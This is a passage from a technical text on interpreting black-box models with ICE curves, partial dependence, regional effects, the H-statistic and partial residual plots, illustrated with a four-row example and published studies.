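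A clean split between colours does not prove that the model uses the second feature. If the four rows had a third feature that always equalled x2, colouring by it would separate the lines perfectly, even though the formula doesn't contain it. Colouring by each row's original x1 would also separate them, because low values of x1 occur only with x2 = 0. When features are correlated, the colours show which observations have which kind of curve. To find out whether the model responds to a feature, the analyst has to change it and see whether the curve changes.

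One colour scheme may also be too few. Herbinger and colleagues simulated data from

Y = 0.2·X1 − 8·X2 + 8·X2·[X1 > 0] + 16·X2·[X3 = 0] + noise

The slope for X2 is 16 or 8 when X3 is 0, and 0 or −8 otherwise. Colouring the curves by X3 separates these two pairs, but each colour still contains two slopes because the slope also depends on X1. With ten or twenty candidates for the second feature, colouring by each one in turn is slow, and there is no good way to rank the resulting plots by eye.

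### The depression trial

Individual curves are especially interesting when the feature is a medical treatment. Goldstein and colleagues used data on 156 patients from a trial that had randomly assigned people with depression to cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The outcome was each patient's score on the Hamilton scale after 15 weeks, where a lower score means fewer symptoms. They fitted BART, a Bayesian model that adds up many small trees, to predict this score from the treatment and 37 patient characteristics. The model explained about 40% of the variance in the training data.

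With only two treatments, each ICE curve is a line between a patient's predicted score after therapy and after paroxetine. The average line was flat, but the individual lines crossed. When each line was centred at zero for therapy, the values for paroxetine ranged from about −3 to +3 points, where a positive value means a worse predicted score on paroxetine than after therapy. This range is almost 20% of the range of observed scores. Colouring the lines by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with paroxetine for unmarried ones.

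DeRubeis, Cohen and colleagues (2014), in *The Personalized Advantage Index*, analysed the same trial with a regression model. Of the 154 patients with final scores, 104 were on medication and 50 in therapy, and 37.7% were married or living with a partner. The two treatments produced similar improvements on average, in line with the flat curve. Here too, having a partner favoured therapy. Since the patients are nearly the same, this confirms that the pattern doesn't depend on BART, but it isn't evidence that the pattern would appear in another trial.

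The size of the individual effects is less certain than their direction. DeRubeis and colleagues also used a regression to predict each patient's score under both treatments, in effect a two-point ICE curve. The two predictions differed by 4.2 points on average, more than the largest differences in the BART plot. Under the British guideline they cite, a 3-point difference is clinically significant, so the choice of model affects how many patients seem clearly better suited to one treatment. The regression's predictions missed the actual scores by 4.9 points on average.

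Random assignment allowed DeRubeis and colleagues to test their predictions. Among the 92 patients with a predicted difference of at least 3 points, those who received the treatment predicted to be better for them ended up 3.6 points lower on average than those who received the other. In the full sample, the difference was 1.8 points and not statistically significant. They made each patient's predictions with a model fitted to the other patients, but they used the whole sample to choose the five characteristics that interact with treatment, which probably makes the result too favourable. Even so, it supports individual differences much more strongly than crossing lines alone. Goldstein and colleagues used a visual lineup test for their own check, comparing the real plot with plots from simulated additive data.

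### What the curves leave open

Parallel curves for one feature don't make the whole model additive. Consider

f(x1, x2, x3) = x1 + x2·x3

Every ICE curve for x1 is a straight line with a slope of 1, as it would be in a model with no interactions. Herbinger and colleagues prove more generally that mean-centred ICE curves contain only the effect of the feature of interest and its interactions with other features. Terms that involve only the other features drop out. To find the interaction between x2 and x3, the analyst has to plot ICE curves for x2 or x3.

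The curves also cover only the combinations of the other features that occur in the plotted rows. With only rows A and B of the four-row data, the ICE plot for x1 would have shown a single line and no sign of the interaction in the formula.

When the curves differ, their shapes provide some information about the formula. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) gives an example in which the ICE curves are parabolas, some opening upwards and some downwards, with an average near zero. It argues that the plot reveals the hidden effect without showing whether the function is additive or multiplicative. This is slightly overstated, because curves that are not parallel rule out additivity in the feature of interest, and if all the centred curves are multiples of one shape, the model behaves like that shape times a factor that varies between observations. The plot can't show how the other features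 produce that factor.

An ICE plot can show only one feature of interest, since two would require overlapping surfaces. Even with one feature, a few hundred curves can merge into a solid band. This overplotting tends to hide small groups of unusual observations first, unless the analyst thins or groups the curves.

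## Reducing clutter and measuring interactions

A data set with 5,000 rows has 5,000 ICE curves for each feature. If the plot is 500 pixels high and the lines are one pixel thick, an average of ten curves pass through each pixel. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* calls wide, hard-to-interpret tangles of ICE curves "spaghetti plots".

When thousands of ICE curves overlap, they form a solid band that hides how many curves run through each part of the plot, because a pixel looks the same whether one line covers it or a hundred. If 4,950 curves rise and 50 fall, the falling ones may be invisible unless they leave the band. Crossings in the middle are hidden too. The band's outline is still visible, but it depends on a few extreme observations.

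### Drawing fewer or fainter curves

The simplest remedy is to draw a random sample of the curves. This preserves the proportions on average, but rare groups can vanish. If 1% of the observations have an unusual curve, the chance that a sample of 50 contains none of them is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

so the plot misses the group more often than not. The chance of drawing at least two of its curves is only about 9%, and a reader might dismiss a single odd curve as noise. A 95% chance of drawing at least one takes 299 curves. Six separate plots with 50 new curves each cover about as many observations and are easier to read.

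A stratified sample takes some curves from each of several groups. *SpICE* (2023) recommends combining stratified sampling with transparent lines, and criticizes the software h2o for drawing only ten curves, chosen at the deciles of the observed outcome, however large the data set is. Stratification ensures that curves appear only for the groups the analyst chose. If someone draws ten curves from each of five regions, and the unusual 1% of curves are spread evenly across the regions, the chance of missing them all is still about 60%. Oversampling a small group also makes its curves look more common than they are, so the average line should be computed from all the rows.

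Transparency keeps every curve but makes each one faint. At an opacity of 5%, a single line is barely visible, 20 overlapping lines hide 64% of the background colour, and 100 hide more than 99%. Where more lines overlap, the plot can't show differences in density, and isolated curves are almost as hard to find as before.

Quantile bands replace the curves with percentiles of the predictions at each grid value, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th. They stay readable with any number of rows, but they don't show which predictions belong to the same observation. Suppose half the observations have the centred curve −3, −1, 1, 3 and the other half have 3, 1, −1, −3, as in the four-row example. The outer bands are at 3, 1, 1, 3 and −3, −1, −1, −3. Another model could have those two lines as its curves, and its bands would be identical even though its curves never cross. For curves that are not centred,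 a band whose width changes indicates an interaction, because parallel curves produce a constant width, but a constant width doesn't rule out an interaction.

### Clustering curves by shape

Britton (2019), in *VINE*, proposed sorting the curves into groups with similar shapes and drawing one average curve per group. For each feature of interest, the procedure has three steps:

1. Cluster the ICE curves by their slopes. Clustering by their heights produced groups that a person would recognize as wrong.
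2. Find a rule that describes each cluster, such as "not a working day". A decision tree with a single split looks for the feature and threshold that best separate the cluster from all the other observations.
3. Merge clusters whose rules use the same feature and direction, if their thresholds differ by no more than 5% of the feature's range.

In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, VINE found a separate group of curves for weekends and holidays. The average curve for hour of the day peaks at the morning and evening rush hours, but these peaks are much weaker in that group.

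Britton tested VINE with boosted trees on data about diabetes, Boston home prices and bicycle rentals. The rules described VINE's clusters far more accurately than they described random clusters. In 60% to 66% of cases, the features in the rules were among the three strongest interaction partners according to the H-statistic (explained below), compared with 23% to 30% by chance.

Britton also tried to reconstruct each prediction by adding up the heights of the relevant curves for all the features. This worked better with VINE's curves than with partial dependence curves on all three data sets, and better than with the observations' own ICE curves on two. The second result is surprising because VINE's curves are group averages. Britton suspects that averaging removes instabilities caused by extrapolation. Another likely reason is that adding ICE curves counts an interaction between two features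 twice, once in each feature's curve. None of these tests involved human readers.

The user must choose the number of clusters, and the result can depend heavily on it. In *REPID*, Herbinger and colleagues applied VINE to their simulation in which the curves have slopes of 16, 8, 0 and −8. With two clusters, VINE separated the curves sensibly by the most important interacting feature. When they started with five clusters, VINE merged them into three, two of which still mixed clearly different curves. VINE forms the clusters before it searches for rules, so a cluster may have no good rule, and the rules for different clusters can overlap.

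### Splitting the data into regions

Regional effect plots avoid this problem by searching for the rules directly. REPID grows a decision tree that divides the observations into regions where the ICE curves have similar shapes, then draws a partial dependence curve for each region. It chooses the splits as follows:

1. Compute the ICE curves for the feature of interest and subtract each curve's own mean.
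2. Pick another feature and a threshold, and divide the rows into those at or below the threshold and those above it.
3. Average the centred curves in each group. At every grid value, square each curve's distance from its group's average, then add up the squares over all rows and grid values.
4. Add the totals for the two groups.
5. Try all the other features and thresholds, and keep the split with the smallest sum.
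6. Repeat the search within each group until the tree reaches a maximum depth, the groups become too small or the improvement is too slight.

For a group G, step 3 computes

R(G) = Σᵢ Σₖ [cᵢ(k) − c̄(k)]²

where cᵢ(k) is the centred curve of row i at grid value k, and c̄(k) is the group's average there. In the four-row example, the average is zero everywhere and each row contributes 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, so the total before splitting is 80. Splitting on x2 reduces it to 0, because the curves within each group are identical. If a third feature separated row A from the other three rows, a split on it would leave a total of 53.3, so the procedure would prefer x2. Without the centring in step 1, the tree might separate high curves from low ones that have the same shape.

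In the simulation with four slopes, the first split removed 83.5% of the spread, and splitting both groups on the other interacting feature raised the reduction to 97.5%. The reduction is usually smaller on real data. Herbinger and colleagues also fitted a random forest to the survival of 891 Titanic passengers and examined the effect of age. Splits on sex, class, fare and port of embarkation removed only 64% of the spread, but the regional curves are still much more informative than the average. For men in the middle and lower classes, predicted survival falls sharply from birth to age 20 to 30, while for women in the higher classes it is high at every age.

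REPID grows a separate tree for each feature of interest, so the regions for age may differ from those for fare. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduced GADGET, which grows one tree for several features by adding up their totals in step 4. The analyst then has only one set of subgroups to describe, but a shared tree also divides the curves of features that don't need it. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of bicycle rentals, where the hour of the day needs separate curves for working days and days off. A shared tree would divide the curve for humidity in the same way, although humidity doesn't interact with any other feature.

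*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent framework of this kind and measures how much of the disagreement between ICE and partial dependence curves remains in the bicycle data after splitting. With boosted trees, 30% remained after one level of splits, 12% after two and 4% after three. Results for a random forest and a neural network were similar. The paper warns that smooth interactions may require many regions. In the model f = x1·x2, for example, with x2 spread evenly between −1 and 1, the slope for x1 changes continuously with x2. Four equal regions remove about 94% of the spread, but slopes within each region still differ by up to 0.5, and the model does not change abruptly at the boundaries between regions.

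Regional curves can also extrapolate. In the four-row example, the region with x2 = 0 contains only the x1 values 1 and 2, but its curve continues to 4. Stratified partial dependence avoids this by stopping each curve at the ends of its group's range. Because noise or correlation alone can make curves differ, a test proposed with GADGET shuffles the outcomes, refits the model and measures the spread again. After many repetitions, the analyst keeps only the features whose original spread is unusually large compared with the spreads from the shuffled data.

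### Plotting two features together

If the analyst already suspects a particular pair of features, a two-feature partial dependence plot can show their joint effect without any regions. Its height at a pair of values is

PD(x1, x2) = average over the rows of f(x1, x2, uᵢ)

where uᵢ now stands for all the features of row i except x1 and x2. The calculation is the usual loop with two overwritten columns, and the result is a surface, usually drawn as a heatmap. In the four-row model there are no other features, so the surface is the prediction function itself, including its values at the four combinations that never occur.

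Heatmaps can be hard to read. In the user study in *Interpretability-by-Design*, 25 people answered questions about how the hour affects predicted bicycle rentals. They got 54% right with one curve per region and 34% right with a single curve plus heatmaps. The gap was at least as large among the 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert in machine learning. The study did not balance the order in which people saw the two formats, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

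A surface also takes more computation than a curve. A grid with 20 values per feature has 400 points, so with 1,000 rows it needs 400,000 predictions. Twenty features form 190 pairs. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (Inglis, Parnell and Hurley, 2021) arranges the surfaces for all pairs in a matrix, with the single-feature curves on the diagonal. When there are too many pairs, it shows only those with high interaction scores.

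### The H-statistic

The usual interaction score is the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu (2008) proposed in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. If two features don't interact, their partial dependence surface is the sum of their two curves, apart from a constant. The H-statistic measures the departure from this sum:

H² = Σᵢ [PD₁₂(i) − PD₁(i) − PD₂(i)]² / Σᵢ PD₁₂(i)²

Here PD₁₂(i) is the height of the surface at row i's values of x1 and x2, and PD₁(i) and PD₂(i) are the heights of the separate curves at those values. All three are centred to have mean zero over the rows. A value of 0 means no interaction, and a value of 1 means that the separate curves explain none of the surface's variation.

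In the four-row example, the surface has heights of 12, 14, 4 and 2 at the observed points, with a mean of 8. The curve for x1 is flat, and the curve for x2 has a height of 15 or 5, with a mean of 10.

| Row | Surface, centred | x1 curve, centred | x2 curve, centred | Remainder | Remainder squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 5 | +1 | 1 |
| C | −4 | 0 | −5 | +1 | 1 |
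| D | −6 | 0 | −5 | −1 | 1 |

The squared remainders add up to 4, and the squared values of the centred surface add up to 16 + 36 + 16 + 36 = 104. So H² = 4/104, or about 0.04, even though x1 has opposite slopes in the two groups.

Part of the reason is that x1 and x2 are positively correlated, so the separate effect of x2 accounts for most of the difference between the two pairs of rows, and the interaction changes each prediction by only 1. If all eight combinations of x1 and x2 were equally common, the same model would have H² = 40/240, or about 0.17. In a simulation for *REPID*, Herbinger and colleagues also found that H was lower when two interacting features had a correlation of about 0.9 than when the features were independent and their interaction was equally strong.

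The other reason is that the denominator includes the separate effects. Adding 10·x2 to the four-row model leaves every slope for x1 unchanged, but the predictions become 12, 14, 14 and 12, and both single-feature curves become flat. The remainders are still −1, +1, +1 and −1, but the denominator falls to 4, so H² rises from 0.04 to 1. A ranking of feature pairs by H can therefore put a weak interaction between unimportant features above a strong one between important features.

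*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) reports a case like this with boosted trees on simulated data. The only true interaction was between x1 and x2, but H was highest for the pairs x8–x9 and x7–x10, although none of these four features affected the outcome. The paper's own index, which measures how much the importance of one feature varies with the value of the other, identified the right pair. This index can also miss interactions. In the four-row model, the curve for x1 varies by the same amount whether it rises or falls, so the index can reveal the interaction only by measuring how the importance of x2 changes with x1.

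Inglis and colleagues leave out the denominator and take the square root of the average squared remainder, which gives a result in the units of the outcome. This result equals 1 in the four-row example with or without the extra term, so separate effects no longer distort it, although correlation still can. All versions need about n² predictions for each pair of variables, or a million with 1,000 rows, so analysts often use a sample of the rows.

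No fixed value of H counts as large, so Friedman and Popescu suggest comparing the observed H with values from artificial data that contain no interactions. They fit an additive model, shuffle its residuals among the observations and add them to its predictions. Then they refit the full model to these artificial outcomes and compute H again. Repeating this many times shows how large H can get by chance. They warn that a clearly non-random interaction may still have little influence on the predictions.

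H and REPID's criterion give very different results for the four-row model. A split on x2 removes all the spread in the ICE curves for x1, while H² is only 0.04. REPID compares whole curves, including the parts at feature combinations that never occur, while H adds up remainders only at the observed rows. REPID's result is more relevant to an audit of the model, but the low H² is a reminder that an additive model fits these four rows equally well.

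### How much of the model the plots reproduce

Szepannek (2019), in *How Much Can We See?*, measures how closely a partial dependence plot matches the model's predictions:

Υ = 1 − Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − PD(xᵢ)]² / Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − f̄]²

Here f̄ is the average prediction. A value of 1 means that the prediction for every row can be read off the plot. For a random forest fitted to the Boston housing data, the plot for the percentage of lower-status residents scored 0.51 and the plot for the number of rooms scored 0.41. The surface for both features together scored 0.76, so even the joint plot of the best two features missed about a quarter of the variation in the predictions. Reaching 0.93 took six features, which is too many to show in one plot.

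In the four-row example, the plot for x2 differs from the model's predictions by 3, 1, 1 and 3, so its score is 1 − 20/104, or about 0.81. The flat curve for x1 scores 1 − 120/104, or about −0.15. It does worse than always guessing the average prediction of 8, because extrapolated predictions raise the curve to 10. Two of the fifteen features in the Boston forest also had slightly negative scores.

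A low score doesn't necessarily indicate an interaction. Szepannek also simulated an outcome with no interaction, 5·X1 + 3·X2 plus noise, and fitted a random forest to it. The forest's plots scored 0.79 and 0.36 because each left out the other feature's contribution. A high score also doesn't mean that the model predicts the outcomes well.

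## Adding the observed outcomes with partial residuals

Because partial dependence and ICE plots don't use the observed outcomes, they can't reveal a bad fit. In the four-row example, adding 100 to every outcome after fitting the model would make every prediction badly wrong without changing the curves. A partial residual plot adds one point per observation, so readers can see how far the outcomes lie from the predictions and whether the differences form a pattern.

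### The original version for linear regression

A linear regression predicts the outcome with a weighted sum, b0 + b1·x1 + … + bp·xp. Least squares chooses the weights that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. With a single feature, the analyst can draw the fitted line through a scatterplot of the data. With several features, a scatterplot of y against x1 also contains the effects of all the others. The partial residual for x1 removes them, as far as the model knows them:

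y − (b0 + b2·x2 + … + bp·xp) = b1·x1 + e

where e is the ordinary residual. A least-squares fit to the four rows, with x1 and x2 but no product term, gives the prediction 16 − 2·x1 − 6·x2.

| Row | x1 | Observed y | Prediction | Residual | Partial residual for x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 13 | 14 | −1 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 13 | 12 | +1 | −3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | +1 | −5 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −9 |

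A least-squares line through the raw outcomes plotted against x1 has a slope of −4.4. The slope is this steep because the rows with high x1 also have x2 = 1, which lowers the prediction by 6. A line through the partial residuals has a slope of −2, the same as the model's weight for x1.

This agreement is no accident. The slope of a least-squares line through the partial residuals is

cov(x1, b1·x1 + e) / var(x1) = b1 + cov(x1, e) / var(x1)

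and least squares always makes cov(x1, e) zero. If the residuals still tended to rise or fall with x1, a different b1 would have made their squares smaller. The line therefore adds nothing to the table of coefficients, and the information is in how the points lie around it. They can bend away from the line, or one of them can lie far from the rest.

Plotting the ordinary residuals against x1 would also show a bend, but it would hide the overall direction of the effect. Fox (2022), in *Regression Graphics*, points out that such a plot can't distinguish a curve that keeps rising from one that falls and then rises. For x between 0 and 4, for example, x² only rises, while (x − 2)² falls until x = 2 and then rises. They differ by a straight line, 4x − 4, so both leave the same residuals after a linear fit. Partial residuals add the fitted line back, so the two cases look different. An analyst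 might replace x with x² in the rising case, but needs both x and x² when the curve falls first.

Huynh traces the formula to a 1924 article by Ezekiel, and Fox traces it to Ezekiel's 1930 book. Larsen and McCleary published the method in 1972, and Wood published it independently in 1973. Wood called the points "component-plus residuals", a name still used alongside "partial residuals".

### Residuals around a slice curve

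A black-box model has no weight b1 to multiply by x1. Breheny and Burchett replace b1·x1 with a prediction:

partial residual of row i = eᵢ + f(x1ᵢ, u*)

Here x1ᵢ is the row's value of the feature of interest, and u* is a fixed set of values for the remaining features. As x1 varies, f(x1, u*) traces a slice curve. By default, the visreg package sets the remaining numeric features to their medians and the categorical ones to their most common category. For a linear regression without interactions, this gives the classical plot, moved up or down by a constant.

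In an additive model, the choice of u* affects only the height of the curve and its points. Breheny and Burchett show this with a linear regression that predicts daily ozone concentration from solar radiation, wind and temperature. Setting the temperature to 50, 79 or 100 degrees Fahrenheit shifts the line for wind and all its points together. With an interaction, the choice also affects the curve's shape, so readers need to know the values in u*. The current manual by Breheny describes an option, off by default, that prints them.

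Visreg also omits the points by default when the user transforms the vertical axis, for instance from log ozone back to ozone. A mild outlier on one scale can be an extreme one on the other. Rerunning the code from the 2017 article may require version 2.8.1, because Breheny made breaking changes in version 3.0.

### Three baselines for the same residuals

An analyst can add residuals to any curve, not only to a slice. The original four-row model, which includes a product term, has residuals of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The table shows them added to three different baselines.

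| Row | x1 | Partial dependence curve | Slice at x2 = 0 | The row's own ICE curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 12 + 1 = 13 | 12 + 1 = 13 |
| B | 2 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 14 − 1 = 13 | 14 − 1 = 13 |
| C | 3 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 16 + 1 = 17 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| D | 4 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 18 − 1 = 17 | 2 − 1 = 1 |

In all three versions, the vertical distance between a point and its curve is the residual, so any of them can reveal an outlier or a range of x1 where the model predicts too low. The versions differ in what a point's height means.

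When the residuals are added to the partial dependence curve, the points lie close to a flat line. The plot correctly shows that the residuals have no trend along x1, but it looks the same as a plot for a feature that doesn't matter, because adding residuals can't restore an interaction that averaging has removed. Visreg's default gives the same picture if x2 is stored as a number, because it holds x2 at its median of 0.5, a value no row has, and the slice there is flat at 10.

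The slice at x2 = 0 shows the model's rising line for that group, but the points for rows C and D are misleading. Both appear at 17, although their outcomes were 5 and 1. Row C's residual of +1 comes from a prediction of 4 at x2 = 1. The plot adds it to a prediction of 16 for a combination of feature values that never occurs, so the point seems to confirm the extrapolated line. Points around a slice are evidence about that slice only if their rows have values of the remaining features similar to those of the slice.

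Adding each row's residual to its own ICE curve puts the row at its observed outcome, because a prediction plus its residual is the outcome. These points can't mislead in the same way, and each one shows how well the model fits that row. However, the other features still affect their heights. The four points fall from 13 to 1, while the curve for rows A and B rises. With many features, this can hide the shape the analyst is looking for. *Adding Partial Residuals to Adjusted Predictions Plots*, a guide to an R package, gives a simulated example in which partial residuals reveal a curved effect that is not obvious in the raw data.

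A good compromise is to draw several slices in separate panels and put each observation in the panel closest to its value of the second feature. In the four-row example, the panel for x2 = 0 contains rows A and B, both at 13, around a rising line, and the panel for x2 = 1 contains rows C and D, at 5 and 1, around a falling line. Each point is then near the feature combination where its outcome was observed, although the lines still need to stop at the ends of each group's range. If the second feature is numeric, visreg takes slices at its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles and shows each point once, in the nearest panel.

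In Breheny and Burchett's panels for the ozone data, the points show that a slope might depend on a single day, which the curve alone would not reveal. In a regression with an interaction between wind and temperature, wind has no effect on cool days, a moderate effect on mild days and a larger one on hot days. The panel for mild days contains a day with very little wind and a very high ozone concentration. A robust regression, which gives outliers less influence, produces a flatter line for mild days and, unlike the ordinary regression, doesn't predict negative ozone concentrations in strong wind.

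### A forest, a support vector machine and boosted trees

Breheny and Burchett then made the same plot for temperature using black-box models of the ozone data. With default settings, a random forest and a support vector machine (a model that predicts from an observation's similarity to selected training rows) both gave reasonable-looking curves. Neither model supplies standard errors, so the plots have no confidence bands, and only the points indicate how well the curves fit.

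A boosted ensemble with the default of 100 trees was too small to capture the relationship between temperature and ozone, while one with 5,000 trees gave a much more reasonable fit. When boosting stops too early, much of a feature's effect stays in the residuals, so the partial residuals have a steeper trend than the curve. From the curve alone, temperature would appear to have little effect.

The steeper trend shows only roughly how much of the temperature effect is missing. Hot days tend to be calm in these data (wind and temperature have a correlation of −0.46), and calm days have more ozone. If the small ensemble also underestimates the effect of wind, its predictions will be too low on calm days. Many of these days are hot, so part of the trend along temperature will come from wind.

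The comparison also has a weakness in that it uses residuals from the training data. The boosting package had no function for residuals, so Breheny and Burchett wrote one that subtracts the predictions from the outcomes. These residuals nearly always shrink as the ensemble grows, even if the additional trees learn only noise. Breheny and Burchett's conclusion that 100 trees are too few is convincing, but the points can't show whether 5,000 are too many.

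### Residuals from data the model has seen

An overfitted model has learned some of the random noise in its training outcomes along with the pattern. Its predictions for the training rows are too close to the outcomes, so the partial residuals for those rows lie close to the curve or, in an extreme case, exactly on it.

Suppose a model predicts the outcome of the most similar training row. Each of the four rows is most similar to itself, so the predictions are 13, 13, 5 and 1 and all the residuals are zero. A partial residual plot of this model looks perfect with any baseline. If each row is instead predicted from the other three, the predictions for A and B are still correct, but C and D get each other's outcomes. The residuals become 0, 0, +4 and −4, which give a much more realistic estimate of how the model would do on new data.

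Random forests provide such residuals with almost no extra computation. Each tree usually trains on a random sample drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the rows. The out-of-bag prediction for a row averages only the trees that did not train on it. In *Surprising randomForest Results*, Liaw (2008) answered a user whose forest classified all 150 flowers in its training data correctly. The out-of-bag predictions were wrong for 6 of them. Wolski described a larger gap in *randomForest out of bag prediction*. With 5,000 rows and 50 trees, the forest made no errors on its training data and 839 out of bag.

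Both users had run into a quirk of the R package randomForest. According to R Documentation's *predict method for random forest objects*, calling the prediction function without any data returns out-of-bag predictions. Supplying the training data returns predictions from the whole forest, including the trees trained on each row. An analyst who computes residuals by hand can easily use the whole-forest predictions by mistake and get residuals that are too small.

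For a regression forest from this package, visreg uses out-of-bag residuals but computes the curve with the whole forest. This is sensible because the curve should describe the model that people will use. As a result, adding a row's residual to its own ICE curve no longer gives exactly the observed outcome. It gives the outcome plus the whole-forest prediction for that row minus the out-of-bag prediction.

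For boosted trees, neural networks and most other models, the analyst has to hold out some rows before fitting and plot only those, or use cross-validation. Holding out rows leaves fewer points to plot, but their residuals all come from the same model as the curve. Cross-validation gives a point for every row, but each residual comes from a model fitted to slightly less data. The analyst should state in the caption where the residuals come from, since a reader can't tell a good fit from an overfitted one by looking at the plot.

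### When the points follow the true shape

Honest residuals show how large the errors are. Whether the points also trace the true shape of a feature's effect is a harder question, which Cook studied for linear regression in 1993. Suppose the truth is

y = g(x1) + b2·x2 + … + bp·xp + noise

with an unknown curve g, and the analyst fits a straight line for every feature, including x1. The hope is that the part of g that the line misses ends up in the residuals, so that a smooth line through the partial residuals recovers g.

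As Fox explains, Cook proved that this works if g is a straight line or if each of the other features is linearly related to x1. The second condition means that the average of x2 among observations with a given x1 changes linearly with x1. Fox and Weisberg (2018), in *Visualizing Fit and Lack of Fit in Complex Regression Models*, add that the fitting method must be one that would find the right weights given unlimited data.

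A small example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let y = x1², with x1 symmetric around zero, and let x2 = x1² + v, where v is independent noise with the same variance as x1². The outcome doesn't depend on x2 once x1 is known. But a straight line in x1 can't fit the parabola, and x2 can imitate it, so least squares gives x1 a weight of 0 and x2 a weight of ½. The partial residuals for x1 then follow

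x1² − ½·x1² = ½·x1²

apart from a constant and noise. The plot shows only half the true curvature, because the model has attributed the rest to x2. If x2 were x1 + v instead, it could not imitate a parabola. Both weights would be zero, and the points would follow x1² in full.

CERES plots, which Cook proposed as a remedy, work even when the features have curved relationships with each other. Fox, in *CERES plots*, computes one in four steps:

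1. Smooth each of the other numeric features against x1, to estimate its average at every value of x1.
2. Add these averages to the regression as extra columns.
3. Refit the model.
4. Add the contribution of the extra columns to the partial residuals for x1.

In the example with the parabola, the average of x2 at a given x1 is x1². After refitting, that column gets all the weight, and the points follow the full curve. RDocumentation's *ceresPlots* specifies that the model can't contain interactions and that the plot can't be drawn for a categorical feature. In Fox's experience, the result usually looks much like the ordinary plot, and only strongly curved relationships between features cause serious problems.

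*Partial residual plots in generalized linear models* (Cook and Croos-Dabrera, 1998) extended the analysis to models such as logistic regression, which pass the weighted sum through a curved function. For these models, both partial residual plots and CERES plots also require the average outcome to stay well away from its extremes, where that function is far from straight.

### Missing interactions that look like curves

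Cook's result assumes that the curve g is the only thing the model gets wrong. Fox and Weisberg (2017), in *Examples of Effect Displays with Partial Residuals Using Contrived Regression Data*, show what happens when the model lacks an interaction. They generated 5,000 observations from

y = x1 + x2·x3 + noise

where each feature was uniformly distributed between −2 and 2 and the noise had a standard deviation of 1.5. They fitted a linear regression without the product term and drew a partial residual plot for each feature.

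When the features were uncorrelated, the three plots showed no sign of a problem, although the model had missed the whole joint effect of x2 and x3. When each pair of features had a correlation of 0.5, the points for x2 and x3 curved visibly, and those for x1 curved slightly. Neither x2 nor x3 has a curved effect, since the effect of x2 is a straight line for any fixed x3, but a reader would conclude from these plots that both do. Fox and Weisberg report that the false curves become more prominent at a correlation of 0.9.

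Both results follow from what the points average to. Among observations with x2 = a, the average height of the points is

height of the curve at a + average of what the model missed when x2 = a

In this simulation, the model missed the product x2·x3. Among observations with x2 = a, the product averages a times the average of x3. If the features are uncorrelated, x3 averages zero at every a, so the product does too. If the correlation is 0.5, x3 averages about 0.5·a, so the product averages about 0.5·a². This parabola rises from 0 in the middle of the plot to 2 at either end, which is enough to see despite the noise.

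Plotting two features together resolved the ambiguity. Fox and Weisberg drew the points for x2 in four panels, from low to high values of x3. The trend of the points changed from panel to panel while the fitted line kept the same slope, which revealed the missing interaction at both correlations. At a correlation of 0.5, the panels for x1 and x2 also showed faint signs of an interaction that doesn't exist.

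The same thing happened with real data in Fox and Weisberg's 2018 article, which modelled the prestige of 98 Canadian occupations from income, education and type of occupation. In an additive regression, the partial residuals for income curved clearly, as if extra income mattered less at higher incomes. In separate panels for blue-collar, white-collar and professional occupations, the relationship was roughly straight, but steepest for blue-collar jobs and shallowest for professional ones. Because blue-collar jobs cluster at low incomes and professional ones at high incomes, pooling them produced a curve. Adding an interaction between income and occupation type reduced the sum of squared residuals by 19%. Fox and Weisberg caution against taking the significance test for this interaction at face value, because they chose the interaction after looking at the data.

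The additive regression for the four rows has the same ambiguity. Its partial residuals for x1 are −3, −3, −5 and −9. These look like the start of a downward curve, but two straight lines fit them equally well, one flat for rows A and B and one with a slope of −4 for rows C and D. Since x2 changes between B and C, we can't tell from the plot whether x1 has a curved effect or interacts with x2.

If the model misses a curve in one feature, the plots for other features can bend too. When the true function was x1² + x2 + x3 and the features had a correlation of 0.5, the linear fit produced a clear bend for x1 and fainter ones for x2 and x3. Fox and Weisberg therefore advise fixing one problem at a time and redrawing all the plots after each change. Fox later wrote that, in his experience, it is rarely necessary to go one at a time. Redrawing the plots takes little time for a linear regression,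 so the cautious advice is easy to follow.

### What carries over to black-box models

The theorems in this section apply to parametric models, which have a fixed formula with a limited number of coefficients. No comparable theorem guarantees that partial residuals around a forest's slice curve will reveal the true shape of an effect. The equality of slopes depends on least squares. Breheny and Burchett note that it no longer holds for nonlinear regression models, whose fitting procedure gives observations different weights that the plot doesn't reflect. Cook's conditions apply to linear regression, and the 1998 extension covers generalized linear models. Fox and Weisberg use only linear regression in their contrived examples and describe their software as unsuitable for regression trees.

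The formula for the average height of the points applies to any model, as long as the residuals come from data the model has not seen. If the held-out points drift away from the curve of a forest or neural network over some range, the model's predictions are wrong on average there. The drift doesn't show whether the model has missed a curve, an interaction or the effect of a correlated feature. Even if the points follow the curve closely, errors in opposite directions may be canceling out, as they did in the simulation with uncorrelated features. Splitting the points into panels by a second feature is a useful check in both cases. If there are too many points to see a drift, the R package *effectplots*, available on CRAN, computes the average residual in each bin of the feature for any model.

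Some apparent drifts are only noise, especially at the ends of the axis, where few points determine the average. *Automated Residual Plot Assessment With the R Package autovi* (2026) warns that people who judge residual plots by eye tend to read random patterns as faults in the model. One safeguard is to compare the real plot with plots of data simulated as if the model were correct. The autovi package automates the assessment with a computer vision model and a statistical test. A simple version of the comparison for black-box models is to shuffle the held-out residuals among the rows, add them to the curve and repeat, say, nineteen times. If a colleague can't pick out the real plot from the twenty, its pattern is weak evidence of a bad fit.

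## Choosing the scale for a classifier

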